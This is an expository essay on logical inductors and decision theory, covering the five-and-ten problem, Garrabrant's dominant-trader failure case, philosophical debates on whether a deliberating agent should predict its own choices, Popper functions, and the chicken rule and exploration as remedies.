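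For each trader and every whole number b, the algorithm first makes a copy of the trader that can lose at most b dollars. It scales down any trade that might bring the copy's total losses above b dollars in a plausible world.

It then combines all these copies into one large trader, the trading firm. The algorithm numbers all efficient traders. Trader k joins the firm on day k, and its copy with budget b has weight 2^(−k−b). If any of these traders could exploit the market, so could the firm, because it would receive a fixed fraction of that trader's profits and lose at most $2 on all the others combined.

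Finally, a market maker looks for prices at which the firm gains almost nothing. Such prices exist because of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. If each trial price were adjusted by adding the number of shares the firm would buy at those prices, or subtracting the number it would sell, while keeping every price between 0 and 1, some set of prices would stay unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys only shares priced at $1 and sells only shares priced at $0, so it can't profit. The algorithm tries one set of fractions after another until it finds prices close enough to these that the firm can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n. The firm's total gain then stays below $1 forever, so neither the firm nor any efficient trader exploits the market.

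A small case shows how the traders' opinions combine. Suppose only the first two traders on the list care about a certain sentence. At price p, the first buys 0.9 − p shares and the second buys 0.3 − p, where a negative number means selling. If neither is near its budget limits, their total weights are 1/2 and 1/4, and the market maker solves

½(0.9 − p) + ¼(0.3 − p) = 0,

which gives p = 0.70. If the two traders had been listed in the opposite order, the price would have been 0.50. As proofs arrive, a trader that keeps losing exhausts its smaller budgets and has less influence on the price.

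### What a logical inductor learns about programs

The property most useful to an agent is provability induction. Let φ_1, φ_2, … be a sequence of theorems that a program can write down efficiently, however long their proofs are. Then

P_n(φ_n) → 1 as n grows.

If the sentences are all refutable, their prices tend to 0 instead. A trader could otherwise profit from any lasting error. For example, if the sentences were provable but the price of φ_n on day n kept falling below 1 − ε, the trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, make a profit of at least ε, and start again.

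Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2. PA can prove this for each input separately by running the program, but cannot prove it for all inputs at once. A logical inductor eventually gives probability near 1 to "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" by day n, even if running the program on that input would take far longer than n days. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy coming to trust Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of them. The inductor also learns that the probabilities of the three outputs should add up to 1.

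When no efficient method can predict the answers, the inductor assigns probabilities by frequency. For example, it assigns about 10% to the claim that a very distant digit of pi is a 7. The digit must be very distant because an efficient trader can calculate the nth digit by day n, and the inductor must then learn that digit. Similarly, the inductor stays uncertain about a program's output only while efficient traders cannot predict that output.

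Now suppose an agent chooses between the $5 and $10 notes every day. On day n its program is A_n(), its environment is U_n(), and it uses the prices P_n. The sentence "A_n() = 10 and U_n() = 0" can be refuted every day from the text of U_n(). By provability induction, the sentence's price tends to 0, so the market's prices come to reflect how the environment works.

But the conditional rule also divides by the price of "A_n() = 10". Suppose the price of the false combination has fallen to 0.001. If the agent is 50% likely to take the $10, the conditional probability of getting nothing for it is 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, which is too small to change the agent's choice. If the price of "A_n() = 10" has also fallen, to 0.00125, the conditional probability is 0.8. Taking the $10 then has an expected value of about $2, so the agent takes the $5. Provability induction does not rule this out, because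 both prices are tending to 0 as they should. It guarantees the right conditional value only for an action whose probability stays above some fixed positive level.

### Conditional probabilities and expectations

Garrabrant and colleagues define conditional probability for market prices almost as usual:

P(φ | ψ) = P(φ and ψ) / P(ψ) if P(φ and ψ) < P(ψ), and 1 otherwise.

The second clause caps the conditional probability at 1. Early on, the market may price "φ and ψ" higher than ψ, even though the conjunction can't be more probable. At prices of 0.12 and 0.01, for example, the plain ratio would be 12. The clause also gives every sentence a conditional probability of 1 when the condition has probability 0. The authors justify this by the principle that anything follows from a contradiction, but they adopt it mainly because it simplifies their theorems, and they tell readers that they may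 ignore it.

The agent also needs an average of utilities. The framework provides one for any logically uncertain variable, which is a formula that PA can prove picks out exactly one number. "The output of U()" is an example. For a variable X between 0 and 1, the expected value with precision k is

E_k(X) = Σ (1/k) · P("X > i/k"), summed over i = 0, 1, …, k − 1.

The formula above always gives a number between 0 and 1. Multiplying each possible value by its probability and adding the results would be more natural, but until the market's prices reflect that X has only one value, several values might have high probabilities, and the sum could exceed 1. The inductor uses precision n on day n. Its expectations converge, and the expected value of a sum approaches the sum of the expected values.

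The formula reproduces the earlier result for the $10 note. We divide utilities by 10, so that X is 0.5 or 1, and set k to 2. Given "A() = 10", the sentence "X > 0" has probability 1 and "X > 0.5" has probability 0.57 / 0.60 = 0.95. The conditional expectation is ½(1) + ½(0.95) = 0.975, or $9.75.

An agent that applies the convention for probability 0 literally would rate an action at the maximum utility just because it was certain not to take it. If the probability of "A() = 10" is exactly 0, every sentence "X > i/k" has a conditional probability of 1, so the conditional expectation is 1, the highest possible utility. This resembles the chicken rule, but it works only when the probability is exactly 0. At a probability of one in a million, the ordinary ratio applies, and the probability of a false sentence can approach 0 without ever reaching it.

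### Where closure under conditioning stops

Closure under conditioning is the theorem that looks most like a foundation for the conditional rule. If we condition each day's prices of a logical inductor over PA on a sentence ψ, the result is a logical inductor over PA with ψ added as an axiom. The conditional prices therefore have all the properties that follow from the logical induction criterion, including provability induction. We can also obtain an inductor for PA by starting with no axioms about numbers and conditioning on the axioms of PA.

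The proof converts any trader that could exploit the conditional prices into one that could exploit the original prices. It does so with conditional bets, which return the stake if their condition turns out false. In the worked example, a trader can buy one share of "A() = 10 and U() = 10" for 57 cents and sell 0.95 of a share of "A() = 10", which also comes to 57 cents. The package costs nothing, and its value depends on what the programs return:

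| What the programs return | Value of the package |
|---|---|
| A() = 10 and U() = 10 | 1 − 0.95 = gain of 5 cents |
| A() = 10 and U() = 5 | loss of 95 cents |
| A() = 5 | 0 |

This is the same as paying 95 cents for a share of "U() = 10", with the purchase cancelled if the agent takes the $5.

The theorem's usefulness to an agent depends on whether PA settles the condition ψ. The theorem is informative if PA can neither prove nor refute ψ, as when ψ describes a coin toss that the axioms don't mention. The price of ψ then stays above some positive level in the long run. Otherwise, a trader could buy a first share of ψ for at most 50 cents, a second for at most 25 cents, and so on. It would spend no more than $1 but own ever more shares, all of which would pay out in a plausible world that no proof ever rules out. Dividing by the price of ψ is therefore safe, and there is always a plausible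 world in which bets conditional on ψ count.

But if A() is a program that halts, PA can prove what it returns. Suppose it returns 5. Adding "A() = 5" to PA then lets it prove nothing new. Adding "A() = 10" produces a contradiction, and once the deductive process has exposed it, no plausible worlds remain. A trader exploits a market only if its possible gains across plausible worlds rise without limit. With no plausible worlds after a certain day, those gains cannot keep rising, so no trader exploits the market, whatever the prices are. Garrabrant and colleagues deal with this case in a few lines at the start of their proof. The theorem remains true, but a price of $0 for the $10 note satisfies it as well as a price of $10.

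When the agent takes the $5, every conditional bet on what would happen if it took the $10 is called off. Traders therefore earn nothing by valuing the $10 note correctly and lose nothing by undervaluing it, so a wealthy trader can keep an untaken action mispriced.

### What would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false

Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen things one might want from a reasoner under logical uncertainty, including reasonable answers to questions about contradictory states of affairs, or counterpossibles. They designed their algorithm to meet only two of these requirements, that it be computable and that nobody can exploit it in practice, and they show that ten others follow. The ten do not include the requirement about counterpossibles, a case they call "interesting but unclear".

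One example is Fermat's last theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. If someone had asked a mathematician in 1993 what would follow if the theorem were false, the mathematician would have answered that there would be non-modular elliptic curves, which number theorists suspected did not exist. The theorem was proved in 1994, so its falsehood now logically implies everything, including 1 = 2, but the mathematician's answer still seems better.

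The paper gives some reason to expect a logical inductor to give answers of the first kind before the theorem is proved. Until the deductive process has eliminated the worlds in which the theorem fails, the inductor's prices must allow for those worlds, and if the proof takes a long time, its beliefs about them are probably reasonable. But this is an intuition about typical behaviour. In the limit, the inductor assigns probability 0 to the theorem being false, and nothing guarantees that its probabilities conditional on that are reasonable. The paper acknowledges that it has nothing satisfactory to say with confidence about an inductor's counterpossible beliefs.

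An agent's conditional expectations might only need to be reasonable until their conditions are refuted, since it uses them only while deliberating. It would then have to learn what an action implies before learning whether it will take that action. Ken Ribet proved in 1986 that a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem would yield a non-modular elliptic curve, and the proof of the theorem came eight years later. In between, mathematicians knew what a counterexample would imply but did not know that none existed. An agent facing the two notes is in a similar position if it has read in U() that taking the $10 pays $10 but has not yet worked out which note it will take. The definition of a logical inductor does not ensure that the agent learns these facts in this order.

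### How little the criterion fixes

All these guarantees concern the long run. A logical inductor remains a logical inductor if its prices are changed on finitely many days. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of setting every price on day 23 to zero. An agent that makes its only decision on day 23 would then have worthless beliefs when it decides, even though its inductor still satisfies the criterion.

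Waiting longer does not help either, because no program can calculate, for every sentence, when its price becomes reliable. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence and any confidence level short of certainty, such as 99%, a day after which the price would stay above that level if the sentence were a theorem. One could then find out whether a sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while checking whether its price was ever too low after the relevant day. No program can do this for every sentence of arithmetic.

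The criterion also allows inductors to disagree. In the example with two traders, changing their order on the list moved the price from 0.70 to 0.50, and the algorithm works with any order. All inductors eventually agree on sentences that PA can prove or refute. For other sentences, the criterion keeps the limiting probability away from 0 and 1, by a margin that can shrink as the sentence becomes more complex, but it does not select a particular value. It does not guarantee such a margin for the consequences of an action that the agent never takes.

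The criterion rejects any set of prices that never changes, even the coherent probabilities to which a logical inductor converges. If the axioms settle nothing about an endless series of coin tosses, a trader facing fixed, coherent prices can build up a longer and longer description of the tosses, each time adding whichever result is less likely according to the prices. The nth description costs at most 2^(−n) dollars, so one share of each costs no more than $1 in total. No proof ever rules out the world in which all the descriptions are true, and in that world the trader's gains have no limit. (A full proof also has to make the choice between results vary continuously with the prices.) A logical inductor avoids this exploitation because its prices rise in response to such purchases. An agent that used the limiting probabilities in place of the market would therefore lose the guarantee. They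 would not work in the conditional rule anyway, because they give every untaken action a probability of 0.

The algorithm is far too slow to run in practice, and Garrabrant and colleagues present it as a theoretical ideal. Even in theory, it has no obvious way to direct its effort towards a particular question, so an agent making a decision cannot tell it to work out what taking the $10 note would bring before it works out that the agent will take the $5.

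## What goes wrong when the agent becomes confident of its own choice

Suppose the agent facing the two notes becomes nearly sure that it will take the $5. To value the $10 note, it must still divide by the probability of "A() = 10", which can go wrong in three ways. The probability can reach zero, which leaves the value undefined. It can stay positive but become so small that tiny errors determine the value. The value can also be wrong in a way that makes the agent avoid taking the $10, so nothing corrects the error.

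### Zero and nearly zero

The probability reaches exactly zero once the agent has finished computing A() and found that it returns 5. The ratio is then 0/0. The logical inductor's convention for this case supplies a value, but one unrelated to the $10 note.

Just above zero, the formula gives an answer, and nothing marks it as unreliable. Suppose "A() = 10" has a probability of 0.000001. The agent puts 0.0000009 of this on taking the $10 note and getting nothing, and the remaining 0.0000001 on taking it and getting $10. Then

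E[U | "A() = 10"] = (0 × 0.0000009 + 10 × 0.0000001) / 0.000001 = 1,

and the agent takes the $5. If it moves the 0.0000009 from a payoff of 0 to a payoff of 10, the value rises to 10 and the agent prefers the $10. This reverses its decision, although it has changed its mind about less than a millionth of its total probability, and its overall expected payoff has risen by less than a thousandth of a cent.

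In general, moving a probability of δ between two payoffs that differ by d changes the conditional expectation by dδ / P(a). Here is the effect of moving 0.001 between payoffs of $0 and $10:

| Probability of "A() = 10" | Change in the value of the $10 note |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.7 cents |
| 0.1 | 10 cents |
| 0.01 | $1 |
| 0.001 | $10 |

Errors in a betting market need not be random. If they were, an agent that chose every day might recover from this problem, because it would eventually overvalue the $10 note, take it, and find out what it pays.

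### A trader that never has to pay

Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, showed that an agent using a logical inductor can take the $5 forever. His agent chooses once a day. He scales the payoffs so that U_n = A_n / 10, which makes the $5 note worth 0.5 and the $10 note worth 1. The agent uses that day's prices and follows the conditional rule:

A_n = 5 if E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) > E_n(U_n | A_n = 10), and 10 otherwise.

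Garrabrant builds a logical inductor with which the agent eventually settles on the $5 instead of the $10. He starts from a construction like the standard algorithm but gives one trader most of the initial wealth. This trader places conditional bets that keep the expected utility of taking the $5 at about 0.5 and of taking the $10 near 0.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose the dominant trader has 98% of the influence over the price of "U_n = 1" conditional on taking the $10, and the honest traders have 2%. At price p, the dominant trader orders 0 − p shares and the honest traders order 1 − p. The market maker solves

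0.98(0 − p) + 0.02(1 − p) = 0,

which gives p = 0.02. The day then goes as follows.

1. The market values the $5 note at 0.5 and the $10 note at about 0.02.
2. The agent compares the two values and takes the $5.
3. The deductive process publishes the agent's action and its payoff of 0.5. The dominant trader's bets on the $5 were accurate, so it loses nothing on them.
4. The market cancels all bets that were conditional on taking the $10. The honest traders get back their 2 cents a share, and the dominant trader keeps its capital.
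5. The next day begins with wealth distributed as before, and the same thing happens again.

If the agent took the $10 even once, the dominant trader would lose 98 cents on every share it had sold. The trader never takes this loss, because its bets keep the agent from taking the $10. Step 3 assumes that the deductive process works out A_n and U_n by the next day, which frees the trader's money. If the process takes longer, Garrabrant notes, the trader can do the same on a subsequence of days.

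The market still counts as a logical inductor. The standard proof requires every trader to start with some wealth, however little, and the honest traders do. They value the $10 note correctly but never earn anything by doing so. The market's other prices may be very accurate, since it can predict that the agent will take the $5 and receive 0.5.

Only pessimistic errors can last in this way. If a trader inflated the estimated value of the $10 note, the agent would take it, the bets would count, and the trader would lose money. The agent can also miss out on much more than $5. If there were a third note worth $1,000, the same trader could undervalue it too, and the agent would still take the $5. The argument requires only that the chosen action pay more than the trader can make the others appear to pay.

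A commenter, William_S, asked whether a single wealthy trader represents the real difficulty. Sam Eisenstat replied that the dynamics of logical inductors are hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often resort to something like worst-case analysis. He expected problems found this way to correspond to real problems in superintelligent agents, but called that a difficult question. Garrabrant's construction therefore shows that the inductor's definition permits the failure, but not how often it would occur in a market with more ordinary wealth distribution.

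William_S also proposed a repair in which wealthy traders are added before each decision and bet on every action, keeping the probability of each above some ε. Eisenstat objected that this would not make the dominant trader lose any money, because its bets on the $10 count only if the agent actually takes the $10, whatever probability the market assigns to that. A minimum probability would keep the ratio defined and limit its sensitivity to small errors, but the false value could persist. Garrabrant considers making the agent explore, so that it sometimes takes the $10.

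### What proofs can repair

Eisenstat also pointed out that this example has a simpler solution. The text of U_n provides a short proof that the $10 note pays 1. Suppose the market must give probability 1 to everything already proved, and its prices must respect the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". Once someone has proved "if A_n = 10 then U_n = 1", the combination "A_n = 10 and U_n is not 1" must have probability 0. The conditional expectation of U_n given that the agent takes the $10 is then exactly 1, even if the agent gives that action a probability of one in a million, and no trader can change it, however wealthy.

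Another commenter, cousin_it, pointed out that a proof-based agent does not need the chicken rule if it has a halting oracle or is formulated in the corresponding modal logic. He concluded that the failure seems to come from approximating this ideal agent.

Eisenstat answered that researchers want logical inductors for problems where the agent can't prove the payoffs of its actions, at least with the computing power it has, and must generalise from other cases. Suppose the payoff of the $10 note depends on a computation too long to finish before the decision. After studying many similar computations, the market might price "if A_n = 10 then U_n = 1" at 0.999. That leaves a probability of 0.001 for taking the $10 and getting something else, which matters a great deal when "A_n = 10" is itself almost as improbable. A proof would reduce this leftover probability to zero, while generalisation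 only makes it small. Eisenstat thought such cases would require new ideas.

Respecting proofs also has a drawback. If the market has proved "A() = 5" before the agent acts, it must give "A() = 10" a probability of exactly 0. The expectation conditional on "A() = 10" is then 0/0 again, whatever the agent has proved about the note.

### Why thinking longer makes matters worse

As the agent thinks longer, its beliefs about both the notes and its own choice improve. Suppose that early in its deliberation the agent gives taking the $10 a probability of 0.6, and that its prices for the combinations of action and payoff are off by up to 0.02. Its value for the $10 note could then be wrong by 10 × 0.02 / 0.6, or about 33 cents. Later, the prices are off by at most 0.002, but the agent has almost worked out that it will take the $5, and the probability of taking the $10 is down to 0.003. The possible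 error in its value for the $10 note is now 10 × 0.002 / 0.003, or about $6.67, which is twenty times as large as before even though the prices are ten times as accurate.

A logical inductor can become this confident without running the agent's program. If the agent takes the $5 every day, the sentences "A_1 = 5", "A_2 = 5" and so on are theorems that a program can easily list, so by provability induction their prices tend to 1. Provability induction makes the inductor useful for learning about programs, but it also drives the probability of the untaken action towards zero.

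*Logical Uncertainty and Functional Decision Theory* (swordsintoploughshares, 2018) observes that an inductor can consistently believe that its agent always takes the $5, or that it always takes the $10, and in each case the agent acts as predicted. Consistency between belief and action therefore does not ensure the better outcome. The post argues that an agent is protected by uncertainty about its own decision. It suggests finding all the self-consistent outcomes and choosing the best, but swordsintoploughshares sees no thorough way to make an inductor do this.

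In reply, Chris Leong asked why the agent could not forget the harmful self-knowledge. Deleting the sentence "A() = 5" would not be enough, because the agent could work it out again from its program or its record of past choices. The agent would also have to forget whatever makes that inference easy, while keeping what it needs to know about the notes.

An agent that does the opposite of whatever it expects to do cannot correctly predict its own choice. This bears on a thesis in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) that an agent's free choices are not always predictable, even with full information about the agent and its situation and even if it does not choose at random. The chicken rule and exploration deliberately add a little of this contrary behavior to an agent, but the plain conditional rule adds none.

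### Whether a deliberating agent should predict itself

If self-prediction causes the trouble, one remedy is to rule it out. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi have argued that a deliberating agent should not assign probabilities to its own options. Levi's slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes a weak thesis from a strong one. Under the weak thesis, a deliberating agent never assigns an option a probability of 0 or 1. This would prevent 0/0 but still allow division by a probability as small as one in a million. Under the strong thesis, the agent assigns no probabilities to its options, which also rules out dividing by small ones.

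Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, words the weak thesis differently. He requires each option to be a serious possibility, meaning that it is compatible with everything the agent fully believes. A serious possibility can have probability 0. For example, if someone tosses a fair coin forever, the proportion of heads will settle at one half with probability 1, but it is still possible that it won't. Even this requirement fails once the agent has finished running A(), because the agent then fully believes "A() = 5" and taking the $10 is no longer a serious possibility.

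Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, gives two arguments for leaving out the probabilities of acts. One is that an agent can choose without them, because it needs to know only what each act would lead to and how much it would like the result. The worked example with the two notes supports this, since the agent's 60% chance of taking the $10 cancelled out of the calculation.

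His other argument is that a probability, if it exists, should be reflected in the odds at which the agent will bet. Suppose someone offers the agent a ticket that costs $1 and pays $7 if the agent takes the $5 note. Taking the $5 note with the ticket nets $11, so the agent should buy the ticket and take the $5. If the ticket instead costs 50 cents and pays $3.50, the odds are the same, but taking the $5 note nets only $8, so the agent should refuse the ticket and take the $10. The agent's answer depends on the size of the gain, so the odds don't measure how likely it was to take either note.

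Levi takes the betting argument further. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the agent takes the $10. An agent that buys the ticket for up to $1 and takes the $10 loses nothing on the ticket, so its fair price for the ticket is $1. If fair prices are probabilities, the agent assigns probability 1 to taking the $10. By the weak thesis, the $5 note is then not an option. Any agent that assigned itself probabilities this way would have only the best options available, and rules of rational choice would have nothing to exclude. Levi avoids this result by denying that the agent has such probabilities while it deliberates.

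Rabinowicz replies that an agent can be willing to do two things together without being willing to do one of them alone. A driver behind a slow vehicle may be happy to swerve and accelerate, but should not accelerate if he doubts that he will swerve. Similarly, an agent unsure of taking the $10 may decline to pay $1 for the ticket. Levi answers that in his case the agent controls both choices, so it has no room for such doubts. Rabinowicz concludes that bets sometimes measure probabilities poorly, because offering the bet changes the probability. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek gives the example of falling asleep. He is highly confident that he will do so tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars for it, he would lie awake worrying.

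The betting arguments apply even less well to a logical inductor, because the traders that bet on what A() returns are not the agent and do not choose its action. Garrabrant's dominant trader is a partial exception, since its bets influence the agent's choice.

Refusing to assign these probabilities would also leave gaps elsewhere. Spohn notes that an agent without a probability for an act can't have one for any event that depends on the act, because it could work backwards from one to the other. In the worked example, the overall probability of getting $10 is 0.59. It is 0.95 if the agent takes the $10 and 0.05 if it takes the $5. From these three numbers,

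P("A() = 10") = (0.59 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.60.

So the agent could not assign a probability to "U() = 10" either. Hájek adds that someone deliberating could not assign a probability to the choice of a twin who always makes the same choice. A logical inductor assigns a probability to every sentence, including these, so it would need a different design to leave them out.

Hájek answers Levi more directly. An agent can be certain that it will choose rationally and still be uncertain what it will choose, because it takes time to work out which option is best. If an ideally rational agent saw the answer at once, it would have no need to deliberate, and the thesis would really be that rationality crowds out deliberation. Hájek is describing logical uncertainty without using the term. His answer supports the conditional rule's starting assumption that an undecided agent can reasonably give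 both "A() = 5" and "A() = 10" a positive probability, but it doesn't help an agent that works out the answer before it has finished comparing its options.

Rabinowicz also asks Spohn why an agent should give up the probabilities of its acts, even if they were useless, unless they did some harm. The agent may have formed them earlier on good evidence, which it still has when deliberation starts. Garrabrant's example describes such a harm, at least for an agent that calculates its conditional values as ratios. Rabinowicz suggests that these probabilities could also be useful, because an agent can save effort by thinking less about unattractive options that it is unlikely to choose. This would be bad advice for the agent facing the two notes, because it would give the $10 note the least attention once it had come to undervalue it.

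The probabilities of acts matter more directly when an act is evidence about its own consequences. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, discusses Andy Egan's case of an agent deciding whether to shoot a king. Shooting is worth 10 if the agent hits and −10 if it misses, and not shooting is worth 0. The agent may have a brain lesion that makes people both more likely to shoot and certain to miss. At first it gives the lesion a probability of 0.3, so shooting is worth 10 − 20 × 0.3 = 4. But the probability of a lesion given that the agent shoots is 0.75, which lowers the value of shooting to −5. Joyce concludes that the agent must, while deliberating, take account of what it is inclined to do.

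He uses a model by Brian Skyrms in which deliberation gradually changes these probabilities. In one version, each round multiplies the probability of an act by its value divided by the average value of all the acts:

P_{t+1}(a) = P_t(a) · V_t(a) / Σ P_t(b) V_t(b), summed over all acts b.

No act drops suddenly to probability 0. If the agent facing the two notes starts from the worked example, with values of 5.25 and 9.75, its probability of taking the $5 falls from 0.40 to 0.26 after one round. After ten rounds it is about one in 700, and after twenty it is below one in 300,000. The ratio therefore stays defined throughout deliberation, but it soon becomes very sensitive to small errors. If the agent starts out undervaluing the $10 note, the same rule makes it increasingly confident that it will take the $5.

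Joyce holds that an agent should act on its values only once they reflect all the available evidence about what its acts would cause, and only if it can be confident of doing what they recommend. The agent in Garrabrant's construction seems to meet both conditions wherever the payoff has no short proof. It is confident that it will take the $5, it assigns the $5 the higher value, and it receives no evidence about the $10. It cannot discover the mistake through self-knowledge either. Joyce (2007) argues in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* that an agent's beliefs about its immediate acts are so closely tied to the causes of those acts that it is free to believe what it wants about them.

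Some philosophers defend a milder version of Levi's thesis. Katia Vavova objects in *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016) that Hájek overlooks the most plausible form of the view and the best argument for it. She describes the basic idea as being that a deliberating agent should not take into account evidence about what it is likely to do. Hájek reports a similar suggestion from Huw Price, that an agent may have probabilities for its options if they do not guide its decision. But an agent using the conditional rule can't ignore the probability of "A() = 10", because the rule divides by that probability. To ignore it, the agent would need another source for its conditional values.

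### Treating conditional probability as basic

Spohn prefers a decision model by Peter Fishburn that has such a source. It gives each act a its own probability distribution P_a over consequences, and the value of the act is

V(a) = Σ u · P_a(u).

The value exists even if the agent is certain not to perform the act, because calculating it doesn't require dividing by the act's probability. Rabinowicz and Levi accept that an agent could have conditional probabilities of this kind without having probabilities for the acts themselves. Dai's original formula has the same form, since his mathematical intuition gives a separate distribution for each possible output.

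There are independent reasons to think conditional probability need not come from a ratio. Hájek argues in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* that the ratio fails as an analysis of the concept. He proves that every assignment of probabilities has uncountably many trouble spots, some of which are genuine possibilities with probability 0. For example, a dart thrown at random has probability 0 of landing on the exact centre of a board. The probability that it lands on the board, given that it lands on the centre, should be 1, but the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined. Easwaran writes in *Conditional Probabilities* that those who treat conditional probability as basic think the ratio at best happens to agree with it and at worst sometimes gets it wrong.

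Popper functions, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, put this idea into practice. A Popper function gives a value to P(X | Y) for every pair of propositions and treats the ordinary probability of X as its probability given a tautology. Among other rules, it obeys

P(X and Y | Z) = P(X | Z) · P(Y | X and Z).

When P(X | Z) is above zero, one can divide by it and recover the ratio. Now let Z be a tautology, X be "A() = 10" and Y be "U() = 10", and suppose the agent is certain that it will take the $5. The rule then reads

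0 = 0 · P("U() = 10" | "A() = 10"),

which is true whatever the last number is.

The blog post *Mixing and matching conditional probabilities* (2015) shows more generally that replacing a Popper function's values for conditions of probability zero with those of another Popper function gives a third Popper function. For example, two agents could both be certain to take the $5 and agree on every ordinary probability, while one expects $10 from the other note and the second expects nothing. Both agents are coherent, and their shared beliefs don't favour either one.

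The agent's certainty that "if A() = 10 then U() = 10" is not enough to determine what utility it should expect from taking the $10, because an agent certain that it will not take the $10 is equally certain of the vacuously true "if A() = 10 then U() = 0".

Another difficulty is that "A() = 10" contradicts arithmetic, whereas the dart can land on the exact centre. Popper's theory gives every proposition probability 1 conditional on a contradiction. For a logically omniscient agent, it therefore gives every untaken action the highest possible utility, the same odd result as the logical inductor's convention. To get a sensible value for the $10 note, the function must treat "A() = 10" as possible even after the agent has refuted it.

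The agent's confidence in a counterfactual, such as "if I took the $10, I would get $10", is unlikely to supply the missing number. Fusco (2025), in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, argues that this confidence can't differ from the ordinary conditional probability. On assumptions that causal decision theorists and their critics both accept, she finds that three quantities must be equal: the probability of a state given an act, the probability that the state would result if the agent performed the act, and the probability the agent would give that counterfactual after learning that it had performed the act. An agent that is certain not to take the $10 can't calculate the third by ordinary updating, because that would again mean conditioning on something with probability 0.

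A designer could specify that the agent keeps its belief about the text of U() when it supposes that it takes the $10. The agent would then correctly value the note at $10. But the agent is just as certain of the text of A(), which together with arithmetic contradicts the supposition, so the designer must also specify that the agent sets aside either that text or some of the arithmetic. Deciding which known facts to keep under an impossible supposition is very close to deciding which impossible worlds are nearest, the task that the conditional rule was supposed to avoid.

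## Keeping every action possible by the chicken rule or exploration

An agent can keep its conditional expectations defined by taking any action it becomes certain it will not take. Slepnev's chicken rule applies this to proofs, so an agent that proves it will not take an action takes that action at once. *Troll Bridge*, an essay about results by Sam Eisenstat, connects this rule to random exploration through two intermediate versions.

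| The agent takes action a if | What the rule needs | What it ensures |
|---|---|---|
| it has proved that it will not take a | a search for proofs about its own action | no such proof exists, if the axioms are consistent |
| P("A() = a") = 0 | probabilities that respect proofs | the agent never has to divide by 0 |
| P("A() = a") < ε | a threshold ε above 0 | over many decisions, the agent keeps taking a and sees what it brings |
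| a random draw, with chance ε, selects a | a source of random numbers | the same, at a frequency the designer sets |

The proof version solves the five-and-ten problem. If the agent's formal system proved "A() ≠ 10", the agent would find the proof and take the $10. The system could verify this by running the program, so it would also prove "A() = 10" and be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore cannot prove that the agent refuses the $10. It also cannot prove a spurious payoff for taking it. The system proves "if A() = 10 then U() = 10" from the text of U(), so a proof of "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" would let it derive "A() ≠ 10". The agent can therefore prove only a payoff of 10 for the $10 note, and it takes the note. An agent with a limited search must look a little longer for proofs about its own action than for proofs about payoffs, because a proof of "A() ≠ 10" that builds on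 a spurious payoff proof is longer than the spurious proof itself.

If the system is consistent, the agent never takes an action because of the chicken rule. The agent cannot prove that it never will, because a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

The zero-probability version is the same as the proof version if the agent gives probability 0 to exactly the statements it can refute. But an agent with perfectly accurate probabilities could not follow this version. In the discussion under *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, Jessica Taylor compares the rule to the liar's paradox, because an agent might take an action exactly when the probability that it takes that action is 0. Proof-based agents avoid this problem because proofs don't settle every question.

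A logical inductor's prices can approach 0 without reaching it, so an agent that uses one needs the threshold ε. The threshold also limits how much small errors are magnified when the agent divides by the probability of an action. If that probability is at least 0.01, shifting 0.00001 of probability between two payoffs $10 apart changes the action's value by at most 1 cent.

### Exploration that the market cannot foresee

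A() is a deterministic program, so it has no random numbers to draw on. It can use the market's own prices instead. For each day n, let X_n be the sentence

X_n: "P_n(X_n) < ε".

X_n is true exactly when its own price is below ε. The agent looks up the price and explores if X_n is true.

Suppose ε is 0.05. If the price of X_n stayed at 3 cents, X_n would be true every day, and a trader could keep buying shares worth $1 for 3 cents. If the price stayed at 8 cents, X_n would be false every day, and a trader could keep selling worthless shares for 8 cents. A logical inductor allows neither, so the price converges to 5 cents. The agent then explores only on days when the price is very slightly below 5 cents. No trader can profit by buying on those days and selling on the others, because the continuity requirement rules out such orders.

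The market price of X_n must also match how often X_n is true. If X_n were true on a fifth of all days, a trader could buy one share a day for about 5 cents and make an average of 15 cents. The market therefore prices exploration like a random event with a 5% chance. A predictor with more computing power may still foresee it, which changes the agent's behaviour in some problems involving predictors.

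On exploration days, the agent takes the action to which the market assigns the lowest probability given that the agent explores. With two notes and ε = 0.05, it explores each note on about one day in forty.

Researchers have defined two agents of this kind. On days when it does not explore, LIEDT takes the action with the highest value of

E_n(U_n | A_n = a),

and LICDT takes the action with the highest value of

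E_n(U_n | A_n = a and X_n).

The names refer to the evidential and causal rules. LICDT evaluates an action only by what happens when the agent takes it while exploring, as a doctor judges a drug by a randomised trial. The two rules give the same value to any action that the agent takes only when it explores.

### What the exploring agent learns

Suppose utility depends only on the action, in the same way every day, and no two actions have the same utility. LIEDT and LICDT then both converge to taking the best action whenever they are not exploring. Exploration keeps the probability of each action above a fixed positive level, so the inductor's estimate of each action's utility becomes arbitrarily accurate. Once the errors are smaller than the gaps between the utilities, the inductor ranks the actions correctly.

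The five-and-ten problem meets both conditions. In Garrabrant's construction, a dominant trader kept the $10 note undervalued without losing any money. Suppose this trader starts with $1,000 and each day sells ten conditional shares in the $10 note's payoff at 2 cents each, although each is worth $1 if the agent takes the note. Each time the agent explores the $10, the trader loses $9.80, so it can afford 102 losses. If the agent explores the $10 once every forty days, that takes about 4,080 days, during which the agent forgoes nearly $20,000. Afterwards the agent takes the $10 except when it explores the $5, and this exploration costs the agent an average of 12.5 cents a day.

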